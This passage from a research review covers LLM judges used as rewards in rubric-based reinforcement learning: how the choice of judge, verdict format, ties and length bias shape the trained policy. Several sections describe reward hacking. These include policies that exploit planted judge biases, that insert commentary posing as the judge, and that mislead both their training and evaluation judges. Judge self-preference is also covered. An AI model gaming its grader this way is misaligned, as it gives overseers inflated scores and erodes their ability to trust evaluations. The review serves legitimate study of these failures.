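Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their policy was Qwen2.5-32B, which is eight times larger and had already learned to follow instructions. They kept the prompts, rubrics and training settings fixed and used three training judges: Qwen3-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested the trained models on the hard and creative-writing prompts from ArenaHard, which compares answers in pairs, and on PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, with Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluation judge.

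| Training judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policies scored within two points of one another on every test, and the one trained with the smallest judge scored best on two of the tests. The policy trained with Sonnet as the judge came last or tied for last on every test, even though Sonnet also graded the tests.

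However, the two experiments differ less than their conclusions suggest when the gap between judges is measured against the gain from training. In *QUBRIC*, the gap between the best and worst judge is 58% of the average gain on hard prompts, 46% on creative writing and 32% on PLawBench. For the five judges on HealthBench, it is 67%. The gap should also be wider with five judges than with three, by a factor of about 1.4 if the judges' effects are normally distributed. Adjusting for this reduces 67% to 49%, which is within *QUBRIC*'s range. Part of the contradiction therefore comes from *QUBRIC*'s smaller gains and fewer judges, not from its judges being more alike.

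The *QUBRIC* judges also made different kinds of mistakes. People checked 100 verdicts from several judges. Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 1, whereas Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. The annotators could see the judges' labels, which may have influenced them, but the contrast is large. Some of this difference in strictness may have cancelled out under GRPO, which would help explain why the policies were similar.

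### Does a more exact rubric make the judge matter less?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues credit their rubrics, in which they try to put the knowledge needed for grading into each criterion so that the judge only has to look for it. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" gives the judge the explanation to look for, while "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. Four judges agreed with a reference judge at an average kappa of 0.72 on criteria of the first kind and 0.61 on the second. The direction is plausible, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of the second kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

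A judge that gives an overall rating can overlook even an exact criterion. Liu, Harrington and colleagues describe a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric listed a clear statement that they should not do so as essential. The policy's answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini still rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

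In training runs that paired those two judges, they disagreed widely on a quarter of all answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Because its leniency varied from one answer to the next, GRPO can't cancel it completely. In *QUBRIC*, the judge decided each criterion separately and a formula combined the verdicts, so missing an essential criterion always lowered the score by the same amount.

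An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues allows a partial test of this explanation. They trained two small policies with a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, and varied the format of the judges' verdicts. Each format allows eight comparisons between the judges, one for each policy on each of four test sets. The next table is calculated from the average scores, which run from 0 to 1.

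| How the judge gave its verdicts | Average advantage of the larger judge's policies | Comparisons they won |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on each criterion, explanation first | 0.011 | 7 of 8 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with an explanation | 0.019 | 8 of 8 |
| Yes or no on all criteria in a single reply | 0.019 | 8 of 8 |
| Yes or no on each criterion, no explanation | 0.001 | 4 of 8 |
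| Yes or no on each criterion, verdict before explanation | −0.007 | 3 of 8, 1 tied |

The choice of judge mattered most when the judge gave ratings or handled the whole rubric at once, and least when it gave one yes-or-no verdict at a time without writing an explanation first. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to a mistaken verdict, which would explain why the small judge did better when the verdict came first.

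These averages are small, and many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The evaluation judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also belongs to the same family as the larger training judge and may have favoured policies trained with that judge. Still, the pattern fits the contrast between *QUBRIC*, which used separate yes-or-no verdicts, and the five-judge experiment, which used overall ratings.

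Liu, Harrington and colleagues found a larger effect from the judging format. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, policies trained on ratings from GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini scored between 0.296 and 0.317. When the judges instead picked the better of two answers, the GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek policies scored 0.312 and 0.306, but the Gemini policy scored 0.172, below the untrained policy's 0.266. Testing the three judges with ratings alone would not have revealed this drop.

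### Do ties explain the difference?

Judges also differ in how often they give equal scores, which Zhang, Li and colleagues measure in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group whose two answers receive the same reward, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward.

Suppose that a judge scores eight answers, giving six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are tied at 0.8, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 54%. The policy can still learn from this group because the scores are not all the same.

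When the judges decided each criterion separately and explained first, tie rates were between 26% and 38% and differed little between judges. The next table gives uniformity rates, which show more about the effect of format.

| Policy and subject | Qwen2.5-3B, criteria judged separately | Qwen2.5-3B, all at once | GPT-OSS-20B, criteria judged separately | GPT-OSS-20B, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
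| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 4.7% | 25.3% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 8.4% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 2.6% | 33.8% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

On science questions, the small judge gave slightly fewer uniform groups than the larger one when it judged criteria separately, but several times as many when it judged them together. Judging them together also led the small judge to pass more criteria at every position in the rubric. This method takes fewer judge calls and hardly affected the larger judge's training signal, but it removed up to a third of the small judge's.

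More ties did not always produce a worse policy, though. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without explaining its verdicts, all the answers tied in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it explained first. The trained policies scored 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench, respectively. In *QUBRIC*, too, Qwen3-235B produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed than Sonnet did, but it didn't train a clearly better policy. A tied group wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

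Ties probably matter more when a judge gives almost every output the same score. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, a policy wrote plans for programming tasks and a second, fixed model turned them into code. Half of the reward came from running the code, and the other half combined a score for the plan's quality with a measure of how much the plan helped. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B to supply the quality score, it gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans. The resulting system solved 51.5% of the test problems, against 54.9% with a reward model trained to tell good plans from flawed ones. Training on the code results alone gave 52.3%, so the prompted judge added nothing useful. The trained reward model may also have been more accurate, so ties may not explain the whole gap.

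### How a judge's taste for length changes the policy

The five judges' policies differ most clearly in the length of their answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured length on the subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, where they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 4,000 characters. The main test allowed 8,192 tokens.

| Training judge | Answers reaching 4,000 characters | HealthBench score, short limit | HealthBench score, long limit |
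|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 4% | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 0.208 | 0.322 |

An evaluation's length limit can decide which judge seems best. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge beat Gemini's under the long limit but scored below the untrained model under the short one, because nearly all of its answers were cut off. Gemini's policy, which wrote the shortest answers of the four, rose from last place under the long limit to second under the short one. The two columns use different numbers of prompts, but the untrained model's scores differ by only 0.009, so the prompts can't explain changes this large.

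Length does not explain everything. DeepSeek's policy often reached the limit and still had the best score under it.

Developers can also correct a judge's bias toward long answers. When the team subtracted a penalty for long answers from GPT-4o-mini's reward, the share of answers reaching 4,000 characters fell from 43% to 0.2%. The score under the short limit rose from 0.296 to 0.314, nearly as much as it did when DeepSeek replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which gave 0.317.

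The gap also vanished under LoRA, a method that limits how much training can change the policy by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The policies trained with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges both scored 0.295, and answers were much shorter. A judge's preferences may become visible only when training can change the policy fairly freely or runs for a long time.

In *QUBRIC*, Sonnet rewarded longer answers than Qwen3-235B did, and the policy trained with Sonnet as judge hit the length limit more often in testing. This may be why that policy scored slightly lower than the one trained with Qwen3-235B, even when Sonnet was the evaluation judge.

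### Could the differences be luck?

Liu, Harrington and colleagues report repeated runs for GPQA Diamond but not for HealthBench. Their margins of error for the HealthBench scores, about 0.01, cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs for their comparison of judges.

Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated training with the same judge, which gives a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Their HealthBench scores had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.014. If five judges were equivalent, the gap between the best and worst of five runs would average 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.007 to 0.033. The observed gap of 0.043 is larger, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though it could account for much of the gap if the variation was at the high end.

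While developing a reward from two judges, *Judging the Judges* excluded from training the answers on which the judges disagreed most. Excluding 2% of answers lowered the HealthBench score from 0.314 to 0.273, while excluding 5% raised it to 0.330. A real effect of disagreement is unlikely to reverse like that, so single runs in this set-up may differ by several hundredths by chance.

The gap between the top two judges and Gemini is therefore probably real, but the order of the judges in between is not reliable. The differences in length are too large to be due to chance. In *QUBRIC*, chance could easily have produced the differences of one or two points, and could equally have hidden a real difference of that size.

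### Does a benchmark score identify the better training judge?

Training a policy with every candidate judge takes a lot of compute for large models, so developers would like to choose a judge by its benchmark score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works, mostly for reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

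The benchmark scores predicted success well in best-of-N sampling, where a policy writes several answers and the reward model selects one. This is closer to the benchmark than reinforcement learning is, because the policy stays the same. For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but not sufficient. The best reward model depended on the training set-up, and performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply taking the reward model with the highest score.

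The advice about lineage may not apply to judges that developers only prompt. In the five-judge experiment, Qwen3-235B was from the same family as the policy, yet the model trained with it was the second-weakest on HealthBench. In *QUBRIC*, where the policy was also a Qwen model, the two Qwen judges did only slightly better than Sonnet.

*QUBRIC* also illustrates how a well-regarded reward model can fail. The team trained one policy with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, a member of which led the *RewardBench 2* ranking. Answers grew so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits, and the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought it back to 71.4, which was still no real improvement on the starting model. (An earlier version of Sonnet graded these runs, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table of three judges.)

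*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how six reward models ranked on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences with how the policies trained with them ranked. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, and with only six models, even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The correlation of 0.83 in the robot simulations came from versions of a single model, which probably differed in accuracy but had similar biases. Different judges may also reward different habits, such as writing long answers, that a benchmark of correct choices doesn't measure.

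For a small policy, a developer can compare judges by training with each one. In *Judging the Judges*, a training run took about an hour on eight GPUs and cost $1 to $4 in fees for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek.

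## Does training exploit a judge's mistakes, and does a stronger judge prevent it?

A judge's error rate on ordinary answers measures how often it misjudges what a policy writes before training. Training then makes well-rewarded answers more likely, including wrong answers that the judge accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward this way instead of doing the task better.

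If a judge passes every answer that contains a certain phrase, and a policy uses the phrase in one answer out of 1,000, a test on 500 ordinary answers has a 61% chance of including none with the phrase. But answers with the phrase tend to beat the others in their group, so training makes the phrase more common. If each step raises its odds by 5%, the phrase appears in 12% of answers after 100 steps and about 95% after 200.

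Random errors do much less harm because the policy has nothing to repeat. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a judge that passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of right ones, whatever else the answers contain. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, the average reward for a correct answer is 0.8 higher than for an incorrect one, instead of 1, which mostly slows learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen2.5-7B policy still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6% instead of 86%. A trigger that earned the false reward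 only half the time did not spread through the policy's answers.

Those two studies used automatic checkers, not language models. Random errors can also be harmful, and a Llama policy collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of its rewards. Still, Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether a policy can find and repeat it.

### Planting a known flaw in a judge

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. One copy of the judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second copy checked for a single irrelevant feature:

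reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The feature was either a set of particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid layout. The team tested each one on medical prompts from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

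| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Exploitation began at step | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Rigid layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessing | Instructions | Never | – |
| Rigid layout | Medical | Never | – |

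The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. The policy took longest to exploit features that were more common in poor answers, probably because those answers lost reward for other reasons. The team suspects that the two features the policy never exploited were too rare on those prompts. A trial run of 300 steps would have missed half of the six cases.

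Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, but the rigid layout did not. Qwen3-4B also produced this layout less reliably when asked for it directly, succeeding 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

Policies that exploited the judge also did worse on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with one for blessings, and it fell to 36.1 with one for self-praise. The bonus was artificially large and consistent, so policies may take longer to exploit real biases. But the judge was much larger than the policy and otherwise worked normally, so a judge's general ability doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a single flaw that it can find.

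### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that judges make without any planted bias. For medicine and for science, they trained Qwen2.5-7B once with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. Their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's models come from three companies, though OpenAI also made both training judges.

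Every 25 training steps, the team compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts with its answers at the previous check. A criterion was newly credited if the training judge passed it now but had not passed it before. The credit was wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credit that was wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

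If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring a unanimous panel makes the measure cautious. If GPT-5.4 shares an error with a training judge from the same company, that error lowers the rate.

The table shows the exploitation rates alongside the judges' errors on answers from the untrained policy. The middle columns give those errors as shares of all verdicts, where an error is a verdict that differs from the panel's majority.

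| Training judge | Subject | Wrongly passed before training | Wrongly failed before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

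Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, greatly reduced exploitation, but around a fifth of the new credit gained by policies trained with it was still wrong.

The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise because the policy makes fewer real improvements, even if the number of wrong credits doesn't grow. Other measurements show that the policy stopped improving. In medicine, the reward from GPT-4o-mini as the judge kept rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts peaked at 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

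Results were similar on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluation judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance, but the pattern appeared in both subjects.

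Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the stronger judge made them less often. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

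The team also tested a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires unprompted. It closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reversed direction within 100 steps of the peak in that reward. GPT-4o-mini's own reward gave no such warning, since it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

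### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also raise its reward without the judge making a mistake, if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the same model before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

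The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could be misleading or padded is much harder than listing facts that belong in it. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the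 number of false claims rose with the number of claims.

These are correlations, and the team did not test the explanation by training a policy on more balanced rubrics. The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalise the style the policy had learned.

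On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The rating also fell less with a stronger training judge, even though it applied the same rubrics. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The team calculated these two figures separately from the table. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

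### Twelve pairings of a policy and a judge

Judges' mistakes are easier to identify on mathematics problems, which have known answers, than on open-ended questions, where researchers need more models to check the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school problems in GSM8K. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward it gave depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

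The judge's acceptance of the policy's answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but the policy's accuracy on 200 test problems stayed about the same or fell. No pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 3.7 points, about the size of the random error. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while that policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

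The accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step is right until the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

To check whether the policies could learn anything in so short a run, Wang trained them again with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so poor judging may not be why its accuracy stayed flat with some judges. The short run doesn't explain why its accuracy fell steeply with others, because its accuracy hardly changed when the reward came from the correct answers.

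Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could mistake for learning. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that the policy had mostly become less random. Its samples moved closer to its most likely answer, but that answer was not correct any more often than before.

Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how many more wrong answers a judge accepted late in training. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts at the start and F the share it accepts later,

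depth = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A depth of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the seven judges that Wang paired with the smaller policy. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Depth | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
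|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong were exploited less deeply. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge also did better, but size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

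AUC doesn't explain everything either. Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B began with nearly the same AUC and nearly the same rate of accepting wrong answers, but their depths ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. A developer comparing these three before training would have had little reason to prefer one. Even the best judge eventually accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

All of these judges are small by current standards, and they answered without reasoning first. The policies were also trained without a penalty for moving far from their starting point. The depths therefore don't predict what would happen with a frontier model as judge.

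### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy?

Exploitation may instead depend on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. If so, a judge that works well now could fail once the policy becomes more capable than the judge, whereas a good judge should stay useful for longer if only its own ability matters.

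Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of times it accepted the solution. The model at first solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon solved more. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary written as if it came from the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

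When the team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited the judge faster. This fits both explanations, because the change made the judge less able and also widened the gap between it and the policy, which stayed the same.

The team's remedy has the same ambiguity. They also trained the policy as a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns reward when the judge agrees. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. The critic narrows the gap by using the policy's own ability to help the judge, but it also gives the judge better evidence. Critics can exploit a judge too. With no length limit, they won almost every time by length alone, so the team limited them to 150 words.

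Separating the explanations requires comparing different judges with a similar lead over the policy, or different policies with the same judge. Wang planned two such comparisons. In the first, Qwen2.5 3B judged the 0.5-billion policy and Qwen2.5 7B judged the 1.5-billion one. The 3B judge had the larger lead in both size and measured skill, so if the gap explanation were right, its policy should have taken at least as long to exploit it. Instead, that policy reached a depth of 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 1.5-billion policy. The second comparison gave a similar result.

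Both comparisons favour the judge's own ability, but the 12 pairings together can't settle the matter. Wang defined the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy before training)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). With only two policies, the second term takes only two values. Among pairings that share a policy, the gap therefore ranks the judges exactly as AUC does, and the two explanations predict the same order. Only comparisons across the two policies can tell them apart. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

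Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). The pairings therefore barely test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, where the policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge each time. The exploitation rate began near 39% for all three and rose by about 25 percentage points. If a wider gap caused more exploitation, the largest policy's rate should have risen more, so this also counts against the gap explanation, at least over that range. But Qwen3-4B's trouble with the rigid layout suggests that a policy must be able to produce an exploit before it can use it. More capable policies may therefore find flaws that weaker ones can't, even if the judge's ability matters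 more in the experiments so far.

### Judges that reason before they score

If turning off a judge's reasoning makes it easier to exploit, adding reasoning might protect it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to a wide range of requests, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of those that reasoned had learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. The team then used each small judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the reference judge evaluate the trained policies.

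The table compares five of the small judges. Alpha measures their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers.

| Training judge | Alpha | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.897 | Fell in the same way |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Fell in the same way |
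| 4B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the reference judge | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict these outcomes. The judge with the highest alpha led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest did not appear to. The third and fourth judges had almost the same alpha and opposite results.

Every judge that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking, whatever its size. Most policies eventually earned the top mark of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger training judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving far from the starting policy did not prevent reward hacking.

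Among the judges that reasoned, more reasoning helped. The team trained versions of the 8B judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. The 43-token version led to the most severe hacking, and the 982-token version gave the best results. But this protection takes a lot of computation, since the judge can need at least as much as the policy it is training.

The improvement was also partly an illusion. When policies were trained with the two reasoning judges that had imitated the reference judge, their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read the answers from one of the most successful policies and found that it had learned to earn high marks without doing what the user asked. Its answers misled both the smaller judge used in training and the reference judge, and did very well on a public benchmark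 graded by GPT-4.1. Those two stronger judges came from OpenAI, while the training judge was a Qwen model from a different developer. Rewording the reference judge's instructions to warn against the pattern did not stop it from working.

The training judge had learned to reason like the reference judge, so it may have learned some of the same weaknesses. A policy that exploits a shared weakness scores high in both training and evaluation. The problem was therefore not visible in the scores, and the team found it only by reading the answers.

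## What biases does a single judge pass on to the model it trains?

A policy can pick up a judge's biases without exploiting any mistake. Many prompts have several good answers, and a judge that slightly prefers one style will keep rewarding it. Each verdict may be defensible, but after thousands of prompts the policy writes more in that style. Examples include the preference for long answers described earlier and self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants.

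### Does a judge prefer its own answers or just better ones?

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* that OpenAI's o1 rated its own feedback to programming students higher than human experts did. This gap could come from general leniency rather than a preference for its own work. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was correct.

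Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from a simple definition of bias, which is how often a judge votes for its own answer minus how often that answer is really better. This splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − v)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better, u is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and v is the same probability when its answer is better. With a = 0.6, u = 0.4 and v = 0.9, the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

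Only u measures undeserved credit, but a high u doesn't prove self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong is often bad at judging other answers to it too. The team therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, the high u isn't due to the judge having written the original answer.

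They applied this control to four earlier studies with a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the previously measured self-preference. The table shows four of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Difference from its votes for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
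| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

The first row covers a repeat of a well-known 2024 study, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. In the repeat, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own. This removes much of the support for the original claim, but it is only weak evidence that the models are biased against their own summaries, because the samples were small and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. On MMLU, the larger models still showed clear self-preference after the control.

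### Self-preference with a rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges in the format that many training rewards now use, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

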